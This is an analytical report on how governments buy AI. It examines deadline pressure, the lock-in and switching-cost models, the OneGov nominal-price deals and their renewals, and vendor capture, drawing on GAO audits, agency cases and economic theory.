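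Some official language encourages this narrowing. The White House asked for access to frontier language models, a type of product, when it could have asked for results such as faster claims processing or fewer errors. In the Department of War memo, Hegseth went further and ordered a budget review for military exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. The review gives commanders a reason to add AI even when they have found a better method without it.

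Pressures other than the AI race also narrow what governments buy. GAO describes executive orders from March and April 2025 that told agencies to consolidate their buying in GSA and to choose commercial products wherever possible. Both policies make publicly built systems less likely, but GSA's role in them is to handle agencies' common needs efficiently. In another case, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that nobody had asked for, even though there was no deadline.

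Governments still buy specialised AI. Nine of the 13 acquisitions in GAO's sample were for something other than generative AI, including seizure detection for veterans and facial comparison at airports. GAO chose the sample for variety, so the proportion is weak evidence about federal buying in general. A stronger example is Britain, where, according to DSIT, AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, under a fund dedicated to diagnostics. The fund began with a medical task, so imaging networks could look for tools that suited it.

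Specialised products are not always better. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid a vendor to develop a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. The VA retired the system in January 2023, before putting it into production, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost. A general-purpose model may now do many such jobs well. But an agency that buys in a hurry loses the chance to find out whether an alternative would have been better.

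### Arthur's model of an early lead

If agencies prefer products that other agencies already use, a small early lead can become permanent. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the best. He had worked through the mathematics in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

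Suppose that agencies choose between products A and B, one agency at a time and in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each product becomes more attractive with every agency that has already adopted it. For an agency that prefers B, the payoffs are:

- from A: a + s × (number of earlier adopters of A)
- from B: b + s × (number of earlier adopters of B)

Here a and b are what products A and B are worth to the agency before anyone else has adopted them, and s is the value each earlier adopter adds. The agency chooses A if A's lead in adopters is greater than (b − a)/s. If B is worth 10 units more to the agency, A's lead must exceed 5 adopters when s = 2, but only 2 when s = 5. From then on every agency chooses A, including those that would otherwise have chosen B, and each choice adds to the lead.

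Haste could raise s, the influence of other agencies' purchases on an agency's choice. An agency with 30 days to buy has to rely on other agencies' experience, security approvals and contract terms, while one with a year can run its own trials. Nobody has measured s for government AI, so the values are only illustrations, but in the table, raising s has a large effect. The table assumes that agencies preferring A also do so by 10 units, so the lead moves up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game.

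| Gain per earlier adopter (s) | Lead at which all agencies choose the same product | Average number of purchases to get there from a level start | Chance of winning for a product with a head start of two agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 121 | 59% |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 83% |

If A and B start level, each wins half the time, whatever the value of s. Haste reduces the average number of purchases needed to decide the winner from 36 to nine. It also makes a head start more valuable, so a supplier that already has two approved customers when the rush begins is in a good position.

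In Arthur's model, users can't wait to see which technology does better, because their old equipment has worn out and they need a replacement. A race deadline puts agencies in that position even when their old systems still work. Hegseth's memo also contains something that could act like s. He told CDAO to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on those figures. A popular tool would then get money that could make it more popular. (A little-used tool with a large effect on missions could also do well, depending on how CDAO weighs the two.)

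Other parts of Arthur's model fit AI badly. It assumes that users choose one technology and keep it, but an agency can subscribe to two AI models and drop one. It also assumes that the technologies have no owners who can cut prices, while AI companies have offered agencies their chatbots for a dollar. Arthur also found that two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption level off. That may well happen with AI models, because experience with one loses some of its value when a better one replaces it a few months later. Security approvals and connections to an agency's data last longer than any particular model, so permanent leads seem more likely among cloud providers and integrators than among model developers.

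Google's victory over AltaVista has served as an example both for and against moving early. The Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur* cites it as a case of a company getting ahead and then locking in the market. A GSA official who spoke to GAO used it to argue that agencies should avoid committing early, because AltaVista came first and an agency that had tied itself to AltaVista would have regretted it.

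### What happened in hurried purchases

The GAO report gives the most detail on what happens when agencies buy AI in a hurry. GAO's auditors studied 13 acquisitions at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, GSA and the VA, and read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing the damage from natural disasters. Officials found that they would miss key deadlines if they awarded a new contract, so they used an existing one. That contract limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026, though GAO does not give the reason. FEMA's deadlines had nothing to do with a race with China, which suggests that any deadline might push an agency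 toward an existing contract and less testing.

Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, is closer to the military race. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. Because of this haste, officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables that the contracts had never defined. They have since regained some control over vendors by adding performance measures ahead of the follow-on contracts. Maven also awarded small contracts to several vendors to test their products before making larger commitments.

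Slow purchases had problems too. VA leaders told GAO that awarding a contract under the normal rules can take two years, including up to a year for approval, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said traditional purchasing timetables are poorly suited to AI.

Bad terms also turned up without any mention of haste. For a different system that assesses storm damage from aerial images, FEMA failed to obtain certain data rights, so it could not share the results with state and federal partners. Staff noticed that the model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart but did not document this, and FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months. Officials at all five agencies said they lacked access to technical experts. That shortage may explain some of the problems critics blame on urgency.

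An agency under pressure to modernise can still refuse what it is offered. The US Army wanted AI to help its new XM-30 combat vehicles find targets, and received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army refused and began looking for a cheaper arrangement.

GAO's report is good evidence that deadlines can weaken contract terms and testing, but GAO warns that its 13 cases do not represent federal purchases in general, and it did not compare hurried purchases with slow ones. The newest contract it read dates from February 2025, before the White House plan and almost a year before Hegseth's memo, so the report can't show what the latest race policies have done. Those effects may be harder to study because none of the four agencies systematically recorded lessons from its AI purchases, though all four have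 agreed to start.

### Would the same firms have won anyway?

The leading AI companies may win government contracts simply because they have the best models. GAO cites Stanford researchers who found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. Only a few American companies were building frontier models in July 2025, so a slower, open competition among them would probably have chosen most of the four companies that won awards. The awards also followed 18 months of study, which makes haste a less likely explanation.

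To separate the effects of haste from those of quality, researchers would need to compare similar purchases with different deadlines and see whether the hurried ones attracted fewer bidders or went more often to existing suppliers. No such study of AI purchases appears to exist. Bloomberg Government's figures on military contracts awarded without competition are no substitute, because they aren't limited to AI.

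Quality is a weaker explanation for the terms of a deal. FEMA lost the right to require testing because of the contract it used, and would have lost it even with an excellent vendor. An agency also has to decide what it needs before it can compare vendors on quality. If officials ask for the latest general-purpose model within 30 days of release, only a few companies can supply it, and the best of them may deserve to win. If officials instead ask for a way to process disability claims in half the time, the bidders might include a small software firm, the agency's own programmers and someone who proposes simplifying the form.

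Race framing probably affects what governments specify more than which bidder they choose. This can happen without any action by suppliers, so a short list of bidders is not in itself a sign of capture. The short list matters more for dependence, because an agency that never tested an alternative will find it hard to estimate how long a replacement would take.

### The case for speed

Governments have a serious reason to buy quickly. Stanford researchers, whom GAO also cites, found that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate, it grows about twelvefold in the 18 months that GPT-4 took to reach the Top Secret cloud. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but an agency that waits that long will be using a much weaker model than the public can use. It may also be paying under terms that suited the older product.

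Delay also does harm outside defence. DSIT credits AI with helping the NHS to halve treatment time for stroke patients. If that is right, a hospital that took an extra year over procurement would make a year's worth of patients wait longer than necessary. Delay similarly harms veterans whose claims sit in a queue. Auditors rarely record these harms because they examine the contracts that agencies signed.

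The military case for buying AI quickly depends on what rivals are doing. If an adversary can plan operations or find software vulnerabilities faster, buying cautiously could lead to deaths. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential". That is plausible, but it concerns American practice and doesn't show that anyone else is further ahead. The case for speed is also stronger for some uses than others. The military can quickly deploy a model that drafts routine letters and withdraw it if it fails, but a mistake in a targeting system may be irreversible.

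Slow procurement can favour large suppliers. A startup may not survive a two-year competition, whereas Google can keep a bid team on it indefinitely. Clifford proposed quick pilots in DSIT's 2025 plan partly to help startups, and the type of agreement the Pentagon used for its July 2025 awards is meant partly to attract companies that don't usually sell to the government. A fast £50,000 pilot might therefore bring in new suppliers, but a fast contract for three million users would exclude almost all of them. The mechanism that critics of the race describe applies mainly to these large purchases.

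Hegseth's own memo includes a possible remedy. He ordered programme managers to enforce modular designs, with interfaces and documentation good enough for another company to integrate its product without the main contractor's help. He saw this as part of winning the race, because the Pentagon can only keep up with commercial AI if it can replace components as fast as companies improve them. The 30-day criterion might even help, since a system that can take in a new OpenAI model within a month should also be able to take in one from Google. The Pentagon would then not depend heavily on any single model developer.

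As the models become interchangeable, the Pentagon might come to depend more on the company that runs the platform on which they are swapped, because that company would have the users, the security approvals and the connections to the data. Whether modular design prevents this depends on how strictly officials enforce it at the platform layer. The Department of War memo gives them 30 days for new models, 30 days to hand over data catalogues and 60 days to submit hiring plans, but it sets no deadline or measure of progress for modularity.

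## Introductory prices and the cost of switching

A very low price speeds up a government purchase, because an agency that owes a dollar has little to budget for or negotiate. It can also attract a customer who later finds it hard to switch. In 2025 GSA, the federal government's central purchasing agency, arranged for most of the leading American AI companies to sell to federal agencies at nominal prices. Under this programme, called OneGov, GSA negotiates one price for the whole government directly with the manufacturer, whereas agencies used to make separate deals with resellers. The first of these offers expired in autumn 2026, so there is now some evidence of what happens when they end.

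### The dollar deals and their renewal

In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 per agency. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the earlier price was $191 per user per year. The annual bill for an agency with 1,000 users would therefore have fallen from $191,000 to $1.

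Anthropic matched the price for Claude. The distributor, Carahsoft, charged $1 per organisation for the Haiku and Sonnet models only. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives the price as $1 per user, but the distributor's own terms are probably more reliable. Google, xAI and the search company Perplexity offered lower prices. The table combines these opening prices with GSA's current price list.

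| Supplier and product | Opening price | Latest terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 per organisation | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google, Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 until February 2027 |
| xAI, Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 until March 2027 |

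An agency could have bought all five for $3.14.

Microsoft's is the only one of these deals with a published schedule of rising prices, so agencies that signed up knew what they would pay later. Microsoft made its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months, but only for agencies that already held G5, its more expensive government licence for office software, according to GSA. *How Microsoft’s OneGov Makes Copilot Possible (and Affordable)*, a Microsoft reseller's guide, lists the cost for 1,000 users as nothing in the first year, $184,715 in the second and $277,072 in the third. The last two figures are half and three-quarters of the $369,430 a year that Copilot cost before OneGov.

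Buyers of the other products knew much less. A month before the main offers were due to expire, FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reported that GSA had no public plan for renewal. Carahsoft's page for Gemini warned that customers would have to renew at a per-user price but did not list that price. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had told FedScoop in December 2025 that he did not expect the price to stay at $1 but expected the vendors to justify the new price with usage and cost data.

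OpenAI was the first to agree new terms, which run for 27 months from October 2026 and give agencies 50% off the price of tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies meter use of their models. GSA says that agencies make no minimum commitment. OpenAI also waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), and extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments. Anthropic followed in late October with its 40% discount. Google has twice extended its original offer, most recently in November, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

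The bill can still grow quickly under these terms, because an agency that paid $1 for unlimited staff now pays for every query. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) quotes analysts who warn that such costs are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the total. But a higher bill doesn't necessarily mean that the price has gone up. If an agency's staff use Claude for ten times as much work as before, the agency should expect to pay more even if Anthropic has no hold over it.

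GSA estimates that its AI agreements saved about $1.4 billion and gave roughly 3.5 million federal employees access. The savings average $400 per employee, more than twice the old annual price of ChatGPT, though many employees have access to several products. GSA's announcement does not explain the calculation. If GSA multiplied old prices by the number of people with access, the figure includes licences nobody would have bought. An agency with 1,000 staff, of whom 200 wanted ChatGPT, would have spent $38,200 at the old price, but this method would count $191,000.

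### Microsoft's free security upgrade

Federal agencies had accepted a free offer from a large supplier before the OneGov deals. In the early 2020s, after cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help. According to Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services, and the company offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. She sees the OneGov deals as a repeat of this pattern.

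The original investigation, which the news organisation ProPublica published in November 2024, relied largely on former Microsoft employees who had worked on the sales effort. By their account, the company gave agencies the security features of the G5 licence for a limited time and sent consultants to install them, expecting agencies to pay once the free period ended. To switch at that point, an agency would have had to remove working security tools and install another vendor's. Agencies later paid for the upgraded licences. Microsoft replied that it had been responding to an urgent request from the administration, that it had no guarantee of later sales, and that agencies were free to choose other vendors.

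According to the Microsoft reseller's guide, 1,000 G5 licences cost $644,040 a year before OneGov. Only part of that is the price of the upgrade, because an agency that turned it down would still have paid for a cheaper licence.

The former employees' account is good evidence of what Microsoft hoped for but weaker evidence of why agencies stayed, since an agency under attack from Russian hackers might have bought the same tools at full price. In 2025, agencies that had moved to G5 because of the security upgrade were also eligible for free Copilot, though Microsoft may not have planned this.

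### The switching-cost model

The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer give a simple explanation for such offers in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey of research on switching costs. Suppose that two or more suppliers sell the same product over two periods. Each spends c to supply one customer for one period. Once a customer has started with one supplier, switching to another costs s. A discount factor d converts money in the second period into its value in the first, so if d = 0.9, a dollar in the second period is worth 90 cents in the first.

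In the second period, a rival can't profitably charge less than c. A customer who switches would pay the rival c and also bear the switching cost s, so the existing supplier can charge up to c + s without losing the customer. At that price, it earns a profit of s.

In the first period no customer has a supplier yet, and each supplier knows that winning a customer will bring a profit of s later, worth ds today. The suppliers therefore undercut each other until the opening price falls to c − ds, where the initial loss offsets the later profit. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs".

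With c = 100 and d = 0.9, the prices are as follows.

| Switching cost (s) | Opening price (c − ds) | Later price (c + s) | Total paid, in first-period money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 40 | 64 | 140 | 190 |
| 300 | −170 | 400 | 190 |
| 300, if no price can fall below zero | 0 | 400 | 360 |

In the first three rows the customer pays 190 in total, whatever the switching cost. The later price is high, but competition for the first sale has already passed the extra profit to the customer through a lower introductory price. If nothing else mattered, a government that had bought at the introductory price would have no reason to complain about the later one.

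The last row is the troubling one because a switching cost of 300 should produce an opening price of −170, meaning that the supplier pays the customer to start. Suppliers can do some of this through free training and consultants, and Microsoft's $150 million in technical services looks like an example. But if they stop at zero, the customer never receives the 170 and pays almost twice as much overall. A price of a dollar per agency is close enough to zero for this to matter.

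The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The suppliers have the same costs and sell equally good products, and neither costs nor quality changes.
- Each customer buys from one supplier at a time.
- Suppliers cannot bind themselves in the first period to a price for the second.
- All customers have the same switching cost, and suppliers know what it is.

Most of these assumptions fit AI poorly. A rival's model may be clearly better after a year. If the improvement is worth q to the agency, the most the existing supplier can charge falls to c + s − q, where c is the cost of supply and s is the cost of switching. An agency can also subscribe to ChatGPT and Gemini at the same time, and costs per token change quickly.

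Governments can do more about commitment than about the other assumptions. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal buying, has long warned officials about "buying-in", in which a supplier bids below cost and expects to recover the loss on later work. It recommends getting a price at the outset for as much of the programme as possible. Microsoft's Copilot schedule sets prices for three years, but the $1 agreements set them for only one and left the more important later price undecided.

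In a government agency, one official can announce a saving this year and leave a successor to find the money for the renewal. The model leaves out this problem because it assumes that the customer who gets the bargain also pays afterwards.

The model gives a rough check on the dollar deals. With d = 0.9, the opening price reaches zero when s is 111, and the later price is then 211. So if switching costs alone explained a price near zero, suppliers should expect to charge at least 2.1 times their costs later. OpenAI's half-price renewal would be that high only if its ordinary price were more than 4.2 times its cost of serving a customer. Outsiders can't rule that out without knowing OpenAI's costs, but it would be a large margin for a business with several close rivals.

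### What an agency has to pay to leave

In the model, the switching cost s is a single number, but in practice switching involves several separate tasks, and some supply layers require much more of this work than others. The rough costs for each layer are below, except for chips, which agencies seldom buy directly.

| Cost of leaving | Cloud | Model | Application or data platform |
|---|---|---|---|
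| Data transfer | Copy all stored data and pay any exit charge | Small, unless the supplier holds files and past chats | Export the records and the links between them |
| Integration | Rewrite software that uses the provider's own services | Redirect requests to the new model | Reconnect every system that feeds the platform |
| Security approval | Approve a new environment | Small if the new model runs on an approved platform | Approve a new product |
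| Staff habits | Retrain engineers | Retrain everyone who uses the supplier's own chatbot | Retrain everyone who uses the platform |
| Tests and prompts | Check that every system still works | Rerun tests and revise prompts | Check the new results against the old |
| Licences | Possibly pay more to run the same software elsewhere | Pay for two models during the changeover | Replace software the old supplier owns |

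Charges for moving data out of a cloud are the most visible cost of switching and often among the smallest. At an illustrative eight cents per gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would cost $80,000. Google's OneGov agreement halves its charges, according to Leadership Connect, the firm whose contract database supplied the Brookings figures. That would save an agency $40,000 on the petabyte, but the agency would still have to pay programmers to adapt its software to run elsewhere.

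Security approval takes time more than money. FedScoop reported in 2025 that AI companies found FedRAMP, the authorization programme for cloud products, so slow that they sold through Microsoft's Azure or Amazon Web Services while they waited. This was convenient for agencies, but an agency that gets its model through Azure has one more reason to stay on Azure.

The largest cost of changing chatbots may come from staff habits. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the OneGov deals may not create much technical lock-in but have already created behavioural lock-in. FedScoop reported that she told a webinar "I would weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account, with her projects in it. If, for example, each employee loses three hours of work in the change and an hour costs the agency $60, switching costs $180 per person,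 nearly as much as a year of ChatGPT at the old price. Spread over the three years an agency might expect to stay with the new supplier, that is $60 per person per year, the most it should be willing to pay its present supplier in extra charges to avoid switching. That premium would be valuable to the supplier, but it is far smaller than a 300% mark-up.

### Changing a model and changing a cloud

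An agency can avoid much of the cost of changing models by putting a common interface between its staff and the model. Employees type into the same window as before, and the interface passes their requests, and those from the agency's software, to whichever model the agency has chosen. After a change, engineers still have to rerun their tests and rewrite prompts that worked only with the old model, but they don't have to move the agency's records or teach everyone a new tool.

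GSA has built something like this. Its internal chatbot, GSAi, let staff choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a platform where other agencies could try out models for free. GSA handles the security approval, buying and testing, which would otherwise take an agency months, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026). But USAi's free access also turned out to be an introductory price. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs, as Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. Agencies could come to depend on USAi too, though GSA has no shareholders to benefit from overcharging them.

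Switching AI models has been easier in some parts of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) than in others. Its Food and Drug Administration has a chatbot called Elsa, which ran on Anthropic's Claude. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of a dispute over military use, and the agency began moving Elsa to Google's Gemini. Staff could keep using Elsa while engineers replaced the model.

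HHS gave its whole workforce access to Claude in December 2025. On 19 October 2026, with the cheap deal about to end, the department gave notice that it would buy Claude without competition as an interim measure. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quotes the department's reason: "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment". The functions that HHS said only Claude could provide included chat, drafting and summarising, which any of Anthropic's main rivals could offer. Tillipman took the notice as an apparent admission that HHS depends on Claude.

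She is probably right about dependence over a period of weeks. HHS had already used Claude for ten months, and it could not hold a competition, approve another product and retrain its staff before the end of October. The notice is weaker evidence about a longer period, since HHS described the award as limited and said it would later hold a competition to choose several suppliers. It is also uncertain whether the award replaces the department's OneGov purchase. But eight days before GSA announced Anthropic's new price, HHS announced that it would stay with the company, which a buyer with strong alternatives would not usually do.

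Clouds are harder to leave. The US Navy's Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains ships, has a cloud environment designed around Microsoft's Azure, and it has used that design to justify buying from Microsoft without competition. Programmers who use a cloud provider's own database, identity and monitoring services don't have to build those functions themselves. But another provider's services work somewhat differently, so to switch, the programmers would have to rebuild and retest each connection. On a naval system, they would also need new security approvals. HHS and the Navy gave much the same reason for avoiding competition, but the Navy's is much more convincing.

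In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded its cloud market investigation and found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. It blamed technical differences between clouds and charges for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms put Amazon and Google at a disadvantage, because customers could pay more to run Microsoft software on a rival's cloud than on Azure. An agency that leaves Azure but keeps its Windows servers may therefore still pay Microsoft, at a higher rate.

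The 1% figure is weak evidence of high switching costs. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, nobody switches whether the switching cost is 4 or 400, because the existing supplier sets its price just low enough to keep the customer. Customers may also stay because they are satisfied. A higher switching cost lets the supplier charge those who stay more, so the CMA's finding that Amazon and Microsoft had both earned returns above their cost of capital for years is better evidence. But that finding covers business customers as well as government, and very good products can also earn high returns.

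Data platforms are probably closer to clouds than to models in this respect. If the NHS left Palantir, for example, each hospital would have to connect its local systems to another platform. An agency can also lose the advantage of a common interface by relying on the model's supplier for the surrounding software. If it builds its automated workflows in OpenAI's own tools and keeps its documents and permissions there, it has to move or rebuild them all when it changes models.

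### Competition for the first sale

The obvious objection to suspicion of these introductory prices is that five companies made nearly the same offer within a few months, and a supplier with a captive customer doesn't usually cut its price to 47 cents. Axios (2025) reported that the leading AI companies were competing for the government as a client and that the government's choices could influence other businesses. GSA's Laura Stanton has said that agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition, which is a sensible reason to want a low first-year price.

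But the switching-cost model also predicts that several suppliers will cut their opening prices at once, because they expect to profit later from the customers they win. Simultaneous low prices therefore show that the suppliers competed for the first sale, but not whether they will compete for later ones.

A company might also sell below cost as advertising, since a bank may be more willing to buy a chatbot that the Treasury uses. Or it might be confident that people who try its product will like it. In either case, the company can end the low price without having trapped any customers.

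The number of offers also weakens the case for entrapment. An agency that took three of them has three sets of trained users and possibly three security approvals, so it can easily move work from one product to another. *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (Edwards, 2025) overlooks this possibility when it argues that the $1 deals hand power to a few companies and leave the government reliant on them if something fails. An agency that can use only ChatGPT does run that risk. It is unclear how many agencies are in this position, because GSA has published a total of more than 120 orders by May 2026 but not which agencies bought which products.

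The renewals so far only partly support Tillipman's warning in March 2026 that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". OpenAI and Anthropic raised their prices sharply from $1, but they agreed to large discounts lasting more than two years, without minimum purchases, and Google didn't raise its price at all. These terms fit Stanton's view that buying as one customer gives the government more bargaining power, but they also fit suppliers that are still investing in winning customers. OpenAI says its agreement now covers a potential public-sector workforce of about 23 million, most of whom are not yet its customers. Because it charges new and existing federal users the same rate, it can't raise the price for existing users without putting off new ones. Farrell and Klemperer describe this tension, which can keep prices down for as long as a market is growing quickly.

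Better data on renewals could settle much of the argument. The most useful test would compare the price per token that a long-standing agency pays with the price a similar new customer pays for the same model. If suppliers are exploiting switching costs, the agency should pay more, and the gap should be widest where staff have used the product longest. If competition is working, the two prices should be close, and some agencies should switch when a rival becomes better or cheaper. Researchers would need separate data on prices and volumes, since either could increase the bill. They would also need to know how many products each agency was actually using before renewal, and how many firms bid.

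GSA could publish most of this from its own contract records. The offers from Google, xAI and Perplexity all end in February or March 2027, which will provide three more cases. The competition HHS has promised may reveal more, because the department will have to compare Claude with products its staff know less well. If HHS chooses several suppliers and work moves between them, its dependence on Claude will have been temporary. If it writes the requirements around the existing deployment, as it did in October, rivals may have little to bid for.

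## The loss of expertise inside government

To run the competition it has promised, HHS will need people who can identify what its staff want from a chatbot, write the requirements and test the bids. Many public bodies have few such people and turn to suppliers for help. An agency can therefore come to depend on suppliers before it has bought anything, even without switching costs.

### How a seller ends up running the purchase

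Suppose a benefits agency wants to catch fraudulent claims, but nobody on its staff knows much about machine learning. Officials learn what is possible from a salesperson's demonstration and decide they need a fraud-detection model. They ask the company to help draft the requirements. The company describes what its own product does, perhaps in good faith, and rival products score badly against that description. When the agency has to decide whether the product works, the company reports that it classifies 95% of claims correctly.

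Suppose a company advertises a fraud-detection program as 95% accurate, and 100 of every 10,000 claims are fraudulent. If the program is right about 95% of the fraudulent claims and 95% of the honest ones, it would flag 95 fraudulent claimants and 495 honest ones, so about five out of six people it flagged would be innocent. A program that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. An official who knew to ask for these figures might stop the purchase or change it. Without such an official, the company defines the need, writes the specification and tests its own product.

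Sinha sees this pattern in national digital identity systems. Governments wanted to establish people's legal identity, deliver welfare and prevent fraud. They could have done all three with designs that protect privacy, but only a few suppliers were eligible to bid, and those suppliers favoured systems that give private companies access to the data. Sinha blames officials for relying blindly on the suppliers' technical expertise. That may be right, but Sinha doesn't follow any single purchase from start to finish, and some governments may have wanted the surveillance these systems allow.

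### Burton's three forms of vendor capture

The fullest insider account is Burton's *Vendor capture and the limits of fast government reform* (2025). Burton monitored the US tax agency's IT modernisation for the Treasury until spring 2025, and had earlier worked with defence and intelligence agencies. He describes three forms of "vendor capture", in which an agency can't do its job without a contractor, and the contractor uses its influence to become even harder to replace and to charge more. In the terms used for state capture, this is dependence combined with leverage.

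In technological capture, the supplier controls the system, and the agency lacks the technical means or the legal right to run it. Burton's example is the "managed service", where the supplier owns and administers everything. The agency may not be able to see the source code or even copy its own data. Agencies often cause this themselves by forgetting to claim rights to software they are paying for or by asking the supplier to take over the work.

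In intellectual capture, an agency may have the right to run a system, but nobody on its staff knows how. One agency buying network hardware for covert military operations couldn't check it for security flaws, so it had the vendor write and run the security test, which the product passed.

In psychological capture, staff can't imagine working with another supplier, even though no contract or technical obstacle prevents it. Burton once monitored a fairly simple system whose contract was about to expire. When he suggested considering a new supplier, a member of the programme team objected that the current one had been on the phone all night fixing a problem, and asked what small business could do that. Burton compared this to Stockholm syndrome, because the system was crashing. But overnight support is valuable, and a small firm might have struggled to provide it.

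Burton also describes how agencies lose what expertise they have. A few exceptional engineers oversee several systems each, and they are usually about a year from retirement. Over a few months, a contractor hires one of them at a much higher salary, wins more work because the agency needs that person's knowledge, and sends the engineer back to the same system.

The government staff who remain may not know what to demand of a contractor. Burton saw one plan for monitoring the quality of a key software system. The plan's only requirement was a minimum number of billed hours per month, which a contractor could meet by working slowly.

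Burton's testimony as a practitioner is good evidence that these things happen in the US government, but it can't show how common they are. He names no agency or supplier in these cases and gives no count of them, though he says that engineers are constantly hired away. His job was to look for trouble in IT projects, and he has long argued that agencies should build more of their own software.

Maven, the Pentagon's targeting programme, is an example of the first form. Google was the main industry partner until 2018, when it withdrew after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), Palantir now owns the Maven Smart System, the command platform that came out of the programme, although taxpayers paid for its development. The US military and its allies use it under licence. Toh and Mullins argue that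 this leaves the military with limited capacity to oversee the models and data behind life-and-death decisions. But a licence doesn't rule out oversight, since GAO found that Maven's managers had regained some control over vendors by adding performance measures.

### The Air Force's cancelled logistics system

Margaret Mullins, who advised the deputy secretary of defense in the Biden administration, argues in *From Customer to Hostage* (2026) that the government buys technology as if it were pencils or office furniture and treats its own role as unimportant. She traces this to a belief in private markets that spread in the 1970s and 1980s. The Clinton administration then let each agency buy its own technology, gave commercial vendors very favourable terms, and made outsourcing an option for any work outside a narrow list of "inherently governmental" functions. The federal government now spends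 at least $100 billion a year on IT.

Her example is the Expeditionary Combat Support System, ordinary logistics software rather than AI. In 2004 the Air Force chose Oracle to supply the software and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) to adapt it to the service's needs. The Pentagon cancelled the project eight years later, after spending about $1 billion. The Air Force also lost an estimated $8 billion in future benefits.

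Investigators disagreed about the cause. A Senate report blamed the Air Force for ignoring principles that had worked in the private sector. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, studied the programme before its cancellation and interviewed the programme's managers and the contractor's staff. The institute's report, *Expeditionary Combat Support System*, by Aronin, Bailey and colleagues, concluded that too few people in government understood what they were trying to buy. Mullins prefers this explanation, but she also quotes the institute's remark that possibly "nobody in the world" knew how long the system would take or what it would cost. If so, better-informed officials could not have planned it properly either, though they might have refused to start.

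*Root Cause Analysis of the Expeditionary Combat Support System Program* (Bliss, 2013), the Pentagon's own review, explains more of what went wrong. The system was meant to replace more than 420 older ones and serve over 250,000 people. It was 28 times larger than any comparable project, measured by the number of connections to other systems. The review's main finding is that the Air Force had never adequately worked out how its logistics operated or how it wanted them to operate in future. The Air Force's earliest and most damaging management mistake was to give CSC the leading role in writing the requirements. CSC was also short of people who knew Oracle's software, and officials still listed this as a risk in 2010, five years into the programme.

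The Air Force couldn't tell how badly the programme was going. It was supposed to compare what each piece of finished work should have cost with what it did cost, but for a time the programme recorded the two figures as equal in every period, so the comparison could not reveal an overrun. Proper measurement began after a restructuring in late 2010, and by September 2011 it was clear that the programme could not meet its targets. Bliss doubts that earlier data would necessarily have saved the system, but such data would have helped the Air Force give up sooner.

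Bliss also compares this failure with the Navy's success in introducing the same general type of software in the same period. The Navy first ran three pilot projects and used them to develop a way of working that it found acceptable. Both services hired from the same industry and answered to the Pentagon, so outsourcing alone can't explain why one failed. The Navy's knowledge of its own business is a more likely explanation, although its project also differed in other ways.

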